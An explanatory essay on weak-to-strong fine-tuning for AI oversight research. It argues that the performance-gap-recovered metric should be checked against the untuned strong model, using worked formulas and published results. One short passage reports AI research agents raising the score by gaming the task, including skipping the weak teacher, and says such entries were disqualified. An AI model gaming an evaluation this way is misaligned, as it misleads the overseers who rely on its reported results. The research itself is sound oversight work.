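# Should weak-to-strong fine-tuning be judged against the untuned strong model?

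## What is weak-to-strong fine-tuning, and how is its success usually measured?

Weak-to-strong fine-tuning trains a capable AI model on answers from a less capable model, some of which are wrong. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in December 2023 as a laboratory version of a problem they expected later, when people would supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where the capable model ended up more accurate than the model that had supplied its answers, and later work has largely kept that test. A stricter test would also require the capable model to perform better than it does without fine-tuning.

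### People as weak supervisors

Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that set out the method, describes a case where it might not. An assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and nobody reviewing it can say reliably whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls people "weak supervisors" relative to such a system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives much the same example and adds that models already generate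 vast amounts of code.

This is hard to study directly, because where people cannot judge an answer, they also have no true answers to score a model against. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The experimenters have the true answers, but they withhold them from the large model during training and use them for scoring. The method works with any pair of models on almost any task, and nobody has to label answers during an experiment, so experiments run quickly.

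Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model could end up better than the small model that supplies its labels, even though training rewards it for copying those labels and so might teach it the small model's mistakes. They reasoned that a large model that can write complicated code has presumably also acquired much of what it takes to tell whether code follows a user's instructions. If so, the weak supervisor doesn't need to teach it anything new, and the labels only have to indicate the right task. Getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new, is called elicitation. The hope therefore depends on abilities that the strong model has before it is trained on any weak labels.

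### Base models, fine-tuning and prompts

Developers build a large language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples, from which it acquires broad information and a grasp of context. The resulting base model continues text well but does not readily follow instructions, so developers go on to post-training, which produces assistants such as ChatGPT. Post-training includes RLHF and supervised fine-tuning (further training on a dataset chosen for a particular purpose). Burns and colleagues worked with base models, which had only been pre-trained.

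Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, while prompting leaves them unchanged. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) distinguished the main ways of prompting a model. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction in ordinary language, and few-shot prompting adds solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments. They cautioned that a zero-shot test is sometimes "unfairly hard", because without examples even a human can be unsure what form the answer should take.

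Prompting lets us use a strong model on a task without training it for that task. Below, "the untuned strong model" means the strong model before any training on weak labels, used through a prompt or another stated interface.

### The procedure

The experiment needs a dataset with true labels (a label is the answer attached to an example) and two pretrained models of different sizes. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, including SciQ, a collection of science questions. They converted every dataset into yes-or-no problems. For SciQ, the model receives a question with one candidate answer and must output 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. They also balanced the two classes, so that guessing scores 50%. The experiment then has four steps.

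1. Fine-tune the small model on true labels, using one half of the training data. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, which it has not seen. Its predictions are the weak labels. In the language tasks they are probabilities ("70% likely to be correct"), not flat verdicts.
3. Fine-tune the large model on that second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. The result is the weakly supervised student.
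4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy is the strong ceiling, and its score stands for what the large model can do when the supervision is perfect.

All three models then sit the same test, which the experimenters mark against true labels.

Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half of the data, so the teacher never labelled a near-copy of something it had trained on. For the language tasks, they replaced the large model's final layer, which turns its internal state into words, with a two-way classifier, so the student produces a probability rather than a written answer. They decided when to stop training by checking agreement with the weak labels on a separate set of examples, because stopping at the highest true accuracy would have let the true labels influence the result.

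The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" teacher in the paper is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed the outcome into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

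Suppose the teacher scores 60% on the test, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points over its teacher, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. Because PGR is a share of the gap, it doesn't show how large the gap is, and a gain of 1.2 points out of 2 would also give 0.6.

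EleutherAI, a group that studies open-source models, points out that a good PGR depends on the student not being too good at what it is trained to do. The student is trained to match the weak labels, and if it matched them perfectly, it would reproduce every error and end with a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But where the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data even once. In the language tasks, using the true labels to choose the best point to stop training would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Burns and colleagues describe that as cheating and use it only to show how much copying errors lowers PGR.

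### What Burns and colleagues found

Students beat their teachers in virtually every setting. By how much varied a great deal with the task.

Results were best on the language tasks. With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, PGR was above 20% even for very weak teachers paired with very large students, and often above 50% for the largest students. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap.

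Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective raised this to nearly 80%. The loss trains the student towards a weighted mix of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's answer rises over the first fifth of training to a half, or to three-quarters in the largest students. This penalises a confident student less for contradicting its teacher, so the student copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

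How much the confidence loss contributes to the 80% depends heavily on the starting point. In their introduction, Burns and colleagues compare the 80% with the "about half" from plain fine-tuning. In their detailed results, they report that the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. Anyone quoting the result should say which starting point they mean. In absolute terms, OpenAI placed the resulting model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

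The confidence loss also depended on scale, and did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for the smaller students. EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. The confidence loss outperformed plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant.

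Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The student trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled with the teacher's moves, then had to produce the best move in a puzzle position. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% with teachers not much smaller than the student. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign if the student is meant to represent a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues got better results by training in stages, with each model labelling data for a somewhat larger one. This method brought only small improvements on the language tasks.

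The third setting was reward modelling, a component of RLHF in which a model learns to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Here the student usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Staged training did not help. Training the model first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, improved PGR by about 10 to 20%. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers actually align models, so the method gave its weakest result where it would matter most. Burns and colleagues similarly warned that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

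### The test that stuck

These numbers date from 2023, but researchers still use the procedure and the score, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which uses both. Theorists have made the teacher comparison, which judges a student by whether it outperforms its teacher, part of the definition of weak-to-strong generalisation. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues say that it occurs when the student's error is strictly lower than the teacher's, and they use PGR to measure its quality. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, theorists working on the subject have mainly studied the conditions under which the student outperforms the teacher.

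Researchers have also used AI agents to try to raise PGR. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the study, that when they tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

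The agents also raised the score in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and instructed the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

The PGR formula uses the measured performance of the teacher, the student and the ceiling. It does not include the untuned strong model, although Burns and colleagues measured zero-shot and few-shot prompting separately.

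## Why ask for a gain over the untuned strong model, and when does that change the verdict?

PGR leaves out the untuned strong model's score, so a student can get a good PGR even if training on the weak labels made it worse. In the earlier example, the teacher scored 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, which gives a PGR of 0.6. If the strong model already scored 75% with prompting alone, training on the weak labels lowered its score by 3 points, but PGR is still 0.6.

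### An argument about cause

The case for bringing in the untuned model is an argument about cause and effect, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who says that weak supervision produced generalisation is making a claim about what the training caused.
2. What the training caused is the difference between the student and the same strong model without weak labels.
3. The teacher's score does not show that difference. A strong model can be more accurate than its teacher before it sees any weak labels, and it can stay more accurate even if the training teaches it nothing or makes it somewhat worse.
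4. So a student's win over its teacher does not show that weak supervision improved the student. To show that, experimenters need a win over the same model without weak labels.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary teaching. A student who plays chess better than their tutor will probably still play better than the tutor after a month of lessons, but that doesn't show that the lessons helped.

In the world-knowledge experiments described below, the untuned students had large head starts, scoring between 16 and 31 points above their teachers. Theory also suggests that the starting point matters a good deal. In simulations reported in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student with a poor starting point never overtook its teacher, while one with a good starting point did so quickly. Training for too long then moved the student slowly back towards the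 teacher's level, which the paper describes as a widely documented effect. The simulations don't show that a head start is enough by itself, because training did help at first. But a strong model that starts above its teacher and drifts down towards it will, for a time, be worse than when it began but still better than the teacher.

In the second premise, "without weak labels" could mean leaving the strong model untuned or training it in the same way on labels that carry no information. Training on uninformative labels is the cleaner test because it serves as a control arm: fine-tuning on almost any labels may teach a model what form the answers should take. The untuned model is a substitute that needs no extra training run.

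One could object that "generalisation" describes the finished student, whatever it could do before training. In this sense, a student has generalised beyond its labels if it correctly answers questions that the labels got wrong. This is a legitimate use of the word, and Burns and colleagues sometimes use it this way. But they also put "eliciting" in their title, which is a claim about cause, and the weak labels did not elicit the knowledge if a plain prompt already brings it out.

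### The zero-shot baseline of Hase and colleagues

Nobody seems to have published the stricter test as a formal definition of weak-to-strong generalisation. The clearest reason for using the untuned model as a baseline comes from work on a related problem. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can learn to answer hard questions from easy ones. Correct labels for hard questions are expensive and often wrong, so it would be useful if training a model on third-grade science questions could prepare it for harder ones.

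They summarised each result with a score that they called supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are the model's scores on hard test questions: "easy" after supervision on easy questions, "hard" after supervision on hard ones, and "unsupervised" with a zero-shot prompt. SGR is 0 if the easy data worked no better than the prompt, and 1 if it worked as well as hard data.

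Hase and colleagues knew of the OpenAI paper, which had appeared the month before. Among other differences from that paper, they noted that their baseline was an unsupervised model rather than a weaker one. They explained that this matters when the unsupervised strong model greatly outperforms the supervised weaker model, which they had observed in their own experiments. This is the head start that the argument above depends on. They did not say that a student must beat its untuned self for the result to count as weak-to-strong generalisation.

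Their main experiments used Llama-2 70B and four sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college STEM subjects, general knowledge and mathematical word problems. They divided the questions by several measures of difficulty. In school science, for example, questions from grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. Easy word problems took two or three steps of reasoning, and hard ones took six to eleven. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, meaning that easy data brought at least 70% of the improvement that hard data did. They hypothesize that easy questions bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend on difficulty.

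That result does not carry over to weak labels. The labels for the easy questions came from the datasets themselves, so the model had to cope with a change in difficulty but not with a weak teacher's mistakes. Hase and colleagues also counted solved examples in a prompt as supervision (ten for the science and STEM questions), while other researchers would call a model with such a prompt untuned.

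What does carry over is the baseline. With weak labels in place of easy questions, and true labels in place of hard ones, the same ratio becomes

recovery = (student − untuned) / (ceiling − untuned)

Recovery is 0 if weak supervision added nothing, 1 if it helped as much as true labels would have, and negative if it did harm. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports this score for its weakly supervised students.

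### Three versions of the demand

Researchers who bring the untuned model into the comparison do not all ask for the same thing.

Some researchers look only for a gain over the untuned model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe weak-to-strong generalisation as a way to improve a strong student when reliable labels are scarce, and their recovery score does not depend on how good the teacher is. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, ask the related but more modest question of whether weak feedback can align a strong model without degrading what it can already do. In one of their examples, it could not. GPT-3.5 could easily list words that rhyme with "instruct", but after fine-tuning on pirate-style answers from Falcon 7B, a weaker model, it replied in a suitable pirate voice and offered no rhymes. This is a single exchange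 chosen as an illustration, but comparing the tuned model only with Falcon 7B would not have revealed the loss.

Others expect the student to beat both the teacher and the untuned model. *Allspark* (2026) describes the field as studying whether a strong model can "benefit from a weaker supervisor without inheriting its performance ceiling". To benefit is presumably to improve on the untuned model, and to avoid the teacher's ceiling is to outperform the teacher. However, the phrase describes a research area and does not set a test. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) makes both comparisons, using the teacher alone and the student alone as separate baselines.

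The most modest request is that researchers report the untuned score and let readers judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this by expressing the scores of the teacher, the trained student and the ceiling as gains over the student's initial accuracy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, supplement PGR with a different strong-model baseline. They fine-tune the strong model directly on the small set of true labels that trained the teacher, then compare it with the weakly supervised student. This shows a developer whether using a weak teacher was worthwhile, but it doesn't measure what the strong model could do untuned.

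A gain over the untuned strong model is too lenient a definition of "weak-to-strong generalisation" on its own. If the teacher is better at the task than the untuned model, a student that learns a little from it will pass, which is just ordinary teaching. The name implies more than that, so the definition that requires the student to beat both the teacher and the untuned model fits it best. Reporting the untuned score takes one evaluation and lets readers apply whichever test they prefer, though it doesn't settle what the name should mean.

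Theorists have had less reason to compare against the untuned student, because the students they analyse often start with no ability at the task. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by linear methods, such as a new output layer on top of fixed internal features, or gradient descent from a starting point of zero. They always measure the gain against the supervision the student received. They distinguish three benchmarks (beating the combined supervisors, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on clean labels) and prove that none of them implies another. The untuned student is not among the three. They note that a starting point other than zero would add an offset that needs separate treatment. For a pretrained language model, that offset is the head start it has from pretraining.

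### What the teacher comparison is good for

Comparing the student with its teacher is still useful because it tests whether the student copies the teacher's errors. If a more capable system learned to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, it would be limited to their level. As EleutherAI pointed out, a perfect imitator gets a PGR of 0, so a positive PGR rules out perfect imitation.

Much of the theory explains how a student avoids simply imitating its teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can correct its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the student's gain over its teacher grows with its disagreement with the teacher. Li and Cai show that the kind of mistake matters too. They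 construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the teacher's largest errors, because it then filters them out. None of these results needs an untuned baseline, and a researcher who wants to know which mistakes pass from teacher to student is right to compare the student with the teacher.

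To measure copying more directly, Goel and colleagues sorted test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model had answered correctly. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time on average, so it had plainly not just copied the teacher. They attribute this figure to elicitation. The student was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge that passed from teacher to student.

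But the student averaged 75.1% accuracy before training. It could presumably already answer many of these questions correctly, including some that the ceiling model later got wrong, so neither percentage measures what the weak labels added. Measuring that would require sorting the untuned student's answers in the same way and comparing the two results.

A large head start also makes PGR a poor test of whether the student has copied the teacher's mistakes. Copying them first lowers the student's score from its starting point, but PGR stays positive until the score falls to the teacher's level, which may be a long way down. In the opening example, PGR was 0.6 even though the student dropped from 75% to 72%, possibly because it had picked up some of the teacher's errors.

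### From PGR to recovery

A formula connects the two scores. Let W be the teacher's score, B the untuned strong model's, S the student's and C the ceiling, with C higher than both W and B.

Suppose the experimenters do nothing at all to the strong model. The "student" is then the untuned model, so S equals B, and its PGR is

PGR₀ = (B − W) / (C − W)

This is the PGR that the strong model gets for free. To see how much any further training contributes, split the student's lead over its teacher into the head start and the gain from training:

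S − W = (B − W) + (S − B)

By the definition of recovery, the gain S − B equals recovery × (C − B). Substituting this and dividing everything by C − W gives

PGR = PGR₀ + recovery × (C − B) / (C − W)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the head start leaves open, which is 1 − PGR₀. So

PGR = PGR₀ + (1 − PGR₀) × recovery

With a teacher at 60%, a student at 72% and a ceiling at 80%, PGR is 0.6 whatever the untuned model scores. Recovery depends on it heavily:

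- If the untuned model scores 75%, PGR₀ is 0.75 and recovery is −0.6.
- If it scores 68%, PGR₀ is 0.4 and recovery is 0.33.
- If it scores 50%, PGR₀ is −0.5 and recovery is 0.73.

Rearranging the formula shows when the two scores part company:

PGR − recovery = PGR₀ × (1 − recovery)

PGR and the score measured from the untuned model agree if the untuned model matches the teacher or the student reaches the ceiling. For a student below the ceiling, PGR is higher when the untuned model starts ahead of the teacher and lower when it starts behind. The scores differ most when the untuned model starts far ahead and training adds little.

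PGR₀ also rises as the teacher gets worse. With an untuned model at 75% and a ceiling at 80%, PGR₀ is 0.5 for a teacher at 70%, 0.75 for a teacher at 60% and 0.88 for a teacher at 40%. This is awkward because the experiments are meant to represent supervisors far less capable than the systems they supervise. The wider that difference, the more of the gap a strong model may have closed before fine-tuning.

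The choice of baseline doesn't change how training methods rank if the teacher, untuned model and ceiling stay the same, because both scores increase with the student's accuracy. It matters when researchers compare results across models or tasks, or want to say how much weak supervision achieved.

Recovery becomes unstable when the untuned model scores close to the ceiling. If the untuned model scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, a one-point change in the student's test accuracy moves recovery by 0.2, but moves PGR by only 0.05 if the teacher scores 60%. If training on true labels doesn't improve the untuned model at all, recovery has no sensible meaning. Recovery also depends on how the experimenters obtained the untuned score. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every model scored 0.0% without training, so recovery is just the student's score as a share of the ceiling. The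 four raw scores are therefore more useful than either ratio alone.

### When the verdicts differ

Without ties, the teacher, the untuned model and the student can rank in six different orders. The table covers only cases where the ceiling is above all three.

| Order, lowest to highest | PGR | Recovery | Beats teacher? | Beats untuned model? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W < B < S | positive | positive | yes | yes | Improved a model that was already ahead of its teacher |
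| B < W < S | positive | positive | yes | yes | Took the model past a teacher that had been ahead of it |
| W < S < B | positive | negative | yes | no | Did harm, but left the model above its teacher |
| B < S < W | negative | positive | no | yes | Improved the model, but left it below its teacher |
| S < W < B | negative | negative | no | no | Took the model from above its teacher to below it |
| S < B < W | negative | negative | no | no | Did harm to a model that was already behind its teacher |

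The comparisons with the teacher and with the untuned strong model give different verdicts only when the student scores between the two. Otherwise, the student either beats both or loses to both.

Critics of the teacher comparison worry about the order W < S < B. In this case training made the strong model worse, as with the student that fell from 75% to 72%. PGR is still positive, so a paper that leaves out B would report a success.

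When the student improves but doesn't catch its teacher (B < S < W), PGR instead understates the gain from training. Suppose a teacher scores 60%, training raises a strong model from 50% to 57%, and the ceiling is again 80%. PGR is −0.15, which looks like a failure, but the model gained 7 points, nearly a quarter of the 30 it would have gained from true labels.

Without the untuned score, a negative PGR is ambiguous too. In one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. With the confidence loss, the student scored 62.2% against the teacher's 64.9%, a PGR of −0.11. The paper's answer to whether developers should always use weak supervision is mostly no. But its main results don't include a score for untuned Qwen-14B, so readers cannot tell whether weak supervision raised or lowered the model's score.

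Beating the untuned model isn't always harder than beating the teacher. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, the teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion, but the teachers had been fine-tuned on true labels. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the untuned student scored 75.1%. The teacher was 4.1 points above that, the trained student 7.4 points and the ceiling 11.2 points. The order is B < W < S, so the student passes both comparisons. These averages give a PGR of 0.46 and a recovery of 0.66. PGR understates what weak supervision did for the student here, because it leaves out the 4.1 points the student gained in catching up with the teacher.

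### A worked example from world-knowledge questions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues published all four scores for a range of students, so readers can see how much the baseline changes in practice. They used two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3. In each family, the smallest model was the teacher and larger models were the students. Unlike Burns and colleagues, they did not first fine-tune the teacher on true labels.

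The teacher answered multiple-choice questions from the training portions of five benchmarks, including SciQ, that cover science and everyday social situations. The experimenters then fine-tuned each student on a selection of the teacher's answers and tested it on separate questions. The ceiling was the same student's score after training on an equal number of true labels, and the untuned baseline was its score with no additional training.

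The paper is mainly about which of the teacher's answers to keep. The researchers trained a small network, the neural trust function, to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They trained this network on a different benchmark with known answers, then kept only the weak labels it rated highest. For comparison, they trained students on weak labels picked at random, which is closer to ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning. The table shows the students trained on random labels. Scores are average accuracies across the five benchmarks, in percent.

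| Student | Teacher | Untuned | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR₀ | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
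| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The accuracies and recovery figures come from the paper, which gives recovery in percent. The two PGR columns are calculated from those accuracies with the formulas above and do not appear in the paper.

All six students beat both their teacher and their own untuned versions, so they succeed by either comparison. The choice of comparison affects how much credit the weak labels deserve, because each student would have had a PGR of at least 0.69 without any fine-tuning. In the best-known result of Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap with plain fine-tuning. The two figures come from different tasks and differently prepared teachers, but they show that a model can have a PGR well above 0.5 without learning anything from its teacher.

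OLMo2-13B shows the difference most clearly. Its PGR is (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83, but the untuned model would have scored 0.81. Weak supervision added 0.9 points of accuracy and true labels added 7.4, so recovery measured from the untuned model is 0.12. The significance tests the paper describes compare the filtered students with the ceiling, so they don't settle whether 0.9 points is more than noise. The teacher was wrong on more than half of the test questions, and a student that copied it faithfully would have lost about 30 points. The high PGR correctly indicates that the student avoided this loss, but it doesn't show that the student gained much.

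With Qwen3-14B, the choice of baseline hardly matters. PGR is 0.97, and recovery is 0.87 because training on weak labels gained 6.6 of the 7.6 points available. By PGR, weak supervision worked only somewhat better for Qwen3-14B than for OLMo2-13B, but by recovery it worked about seven times as well.

The baseline also affects how valuable the trust function appears. When OLMo2-13B trained on the filtered labels, its accuracy rose to 80.9%. PGR rises from 0.83 to 0.99, which looks like a small improvement to a method that already worked, while recovery rises from 0.12 to 0.96. For the Qwen3 teacher, the paper reports that 98% of the labels the trust function kept were correct, so those students trained on nearly true labels.

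We can't tell from recovery why a student improved. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained each teacher on a random selection of its own answers. OLMo2-1B rose from 43.1% to 49.0%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 52.6% to 59.2%. The untuned model and the teacher are the same in these runs, so PGR equals recovery, at 0.91 for OLMo2-1B and 0.71 for Qwen3-0.6B. Neither model can have learned new facts from its own answers. More likely, training made it better at the multiple-choice format or more consistent in using what it knew. These gains of 5.9 and 6.6 points are about as large as the 6.6 points Qwen3-14B gained from its teacher's labels.

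## Do the classification results pass the stricter comparison?

The best-known results on weak-to-strong fine-tuning come from yes-or-no language tasks. For most of these results, nobody has published a score for the untuned strong model. A few experiments come close to making this comparison, and their results are mixed. Strong models trained on labels from fairly good teachers outperformed the untuned model, but those trained on labels from much weaker teachers sometimes did worse.

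### Prompting the GPT-4 family

Burns and colleagues saw that PGR might be high simply because strong models can already solve many of the tasks when prompted. To test this, they prompted models of different sizes on seven of their 22 language tasks. Three require moral judgements, and the other four cover science questions, social situations and reading comprehension. In each prompt, they briefly described the task and told the model to respond with 1 or 0.

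They compared six ways of using the strong model, which differ in the labels it receives:

| Method | Labels the strong model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None |
| 5-shot prompt with true labels | Five true labels |
| 5-shot prompt with weak labels | Five weak labels |
| Fine-tuning on true labels (the ceiling) | A training set of true labels |
| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | A training set of weak labels |
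| Fine-tuning on weak labels with the confidence loss | A training set of weak labels |

Only the zero-shot prompt uses no supervision on the task. Even the methods that use weak labels depend indirectly on true labels, because the teacher was trained on true labels for the task.

Zero-shot and 5-shot prompting both worked poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply among the largest models. For those models, prompting with five true labels was competitive with fine-tuning on true labels on many tasks. Prompts with weak labels performed worse than prompts with true labels, but they improved when the weak labels came from better teachers.

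Prompting with weak labels was much less effective than fine-tuning on them when the student was small. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally performed best.

Weak supervision very probably improved the small and mid-sized students. Before fine-tuning, they did badly when prompted, and afterwards they did better than their teachers.

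The largest students are harder to judge. With these students, plain fine-tuning on a whole training set of weak labels did no better than putting five weak labels in a prompt. Five examples can show a model what the questions look like and what kind of answer to give, but five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, so they can't have taught the model much science. The model must have had nearly all of the ability already, and plain fine-tuning was not an especially good way to bring it out.

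This still doesn't compare each fine-tuned student's score with the same model's zero-shot score, which is what a comparison with an unsupervised model requires. Burns and colleagues do not discuss how the two scores compare on the language tasks. They present the prompting results as curves averaged over the seven tasks, without a table of scores, so readers can't work out recovery for each task.

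One early reaction to these curves was that few-shot prompting already recovers most of the gap, so the strong model doesn't need fine-tuning on the task at all. For the largest models, that is roughly right on many tasks. A prompt that matches the ceiling has a PGR of about 1, whereas GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with plain fine-tuning and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. (The comparison is loose, because the fine-tuning figures summarise all 22 tasks and the prompting results cover seven.)

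But the reaction doesn't fit most of the model sizes, where prompting did poorly. It also depends on five true labels, which supervisors wouldn't have if they couldn't judge the answers. When the labels in the prompt came from the weak teacher, the confidence loss usually beat prompting. Burns and colleagues also suspect that the models saw similar questions in pretraining, which would inflate the results of prompting in particular.

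### A gain inside the model

Another experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closer to isolating what weak labels do, although they designed it to test how easily a simple classifier could extract the right answer from a model's internal activations. They trained this classifier, called a linear probe, while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

A probe fitted to the base model with true labels reached 72% accuracy, averaged over a subset of the language tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels and then fitting a probe with true labels reached 78%.

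Both probes learned from true labels, so the 6 points between them reflect what happened to the model in between. Burns and colleagues describe this as closing 60% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning. It is the same arithmetic as recovery, with the probed base model in the role of the untuned model:

(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 0.6

This is some of the best evidence in the paper that weak labels improved a strong model, rather than just leaving it more accurate than a poor teacher. But it does not show that the correct information in the labels caused the improvement. Fine-tuning on uninformative labels might also have made the answers easier for the probe to read, and the experiment did not include that control. The student also needed true labels to reach 78%, and plain fine-tuning on weak labels, without the probe, did noticeably worse.

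### Where the student lost to its untuned self

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared students directly with the zero-shot model on chess puzzles. This is the clearest case in the paper where the stricter comparison changes the conclusion, although chess is not a yes-or-no task.

The pretraining data for these models included chess games written out move by move, from players rated at least 1800. The puzzles use the same format, so the prompt lists the moves that led to the position and the model continues with the next one. An untuned model therefore needs no explanation of the task, and its zero-shot score rises with its size.

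Students of much weaker teachers sometimes scored below the zero-shot model of the same size, so training on weak labels made them worse. Some of these students probably still had a positive PGR, since students beat their teachers in virtually every setting of the paper. Their results would fit the order W < S < B from the earlier table, and they come from the experiments that introduced PGR.

The zero-shot score also changes how to interpret a related chess experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles, then tested them on harder ones. The models outperformed the zero-shot model on the test set as a whole, even after training on puzzles rated 800 or below, but did no better than it on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The training had not carried over to the hard puzzles, even though every label was correct.

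### Gains measured from the student's own starting point

Goel and colleagues accounted for the student's starting point in their measure of success. Their four teachers were Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2, and their three students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. (One of their tables lists the Llama teacher as the 1B model, but the detailed results give 3B.) They trained every student on every teacher's labels for 15 of the original language tasks, using the confidence loss in all 180 runs.

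Training raised the student's average score by 7.4 points, from 75.1%. On each of the 15 tasks, averaged over the 12 pairs, the student started below its teacher and finished above it, though still below the ceiling. These averages therefore show a gain over both the starting score and the teacher on every task.

How much this proves depends on how Goel and colleagues obtained the 75.1%. They trained a classifier layer on top of the strong model, so the score is not zero-shot. They do not state which labels they used to train that layer.

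If the baseline's layer was trained on true labels, it used information that the student never received, which makes the student's gain more impressive. If it was trained on weak labels, it had already learned something from the teacher, and the 7.4 points show only what full fine-tuning added. With either kind of label, the layer may also have missed much of the model's knowledge. In the probe experiment of Burns and colleagues, a classifier trained on true labels scored 10 points below fine-tuning. A good prompt might have scored above or below 75.1%, and nobody has reported which.

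The ceiling may also be too low. Goel and colleagues point out that the teacher correctly answers some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. If we count a question as answerable when either model gets it right, the ceiling rises from 11.2 to 14.1 points above the student's starting point. Against that higher ceiling, the average student recovered 0.52 of the available gain instead of 0.66.

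### The teachers they left out

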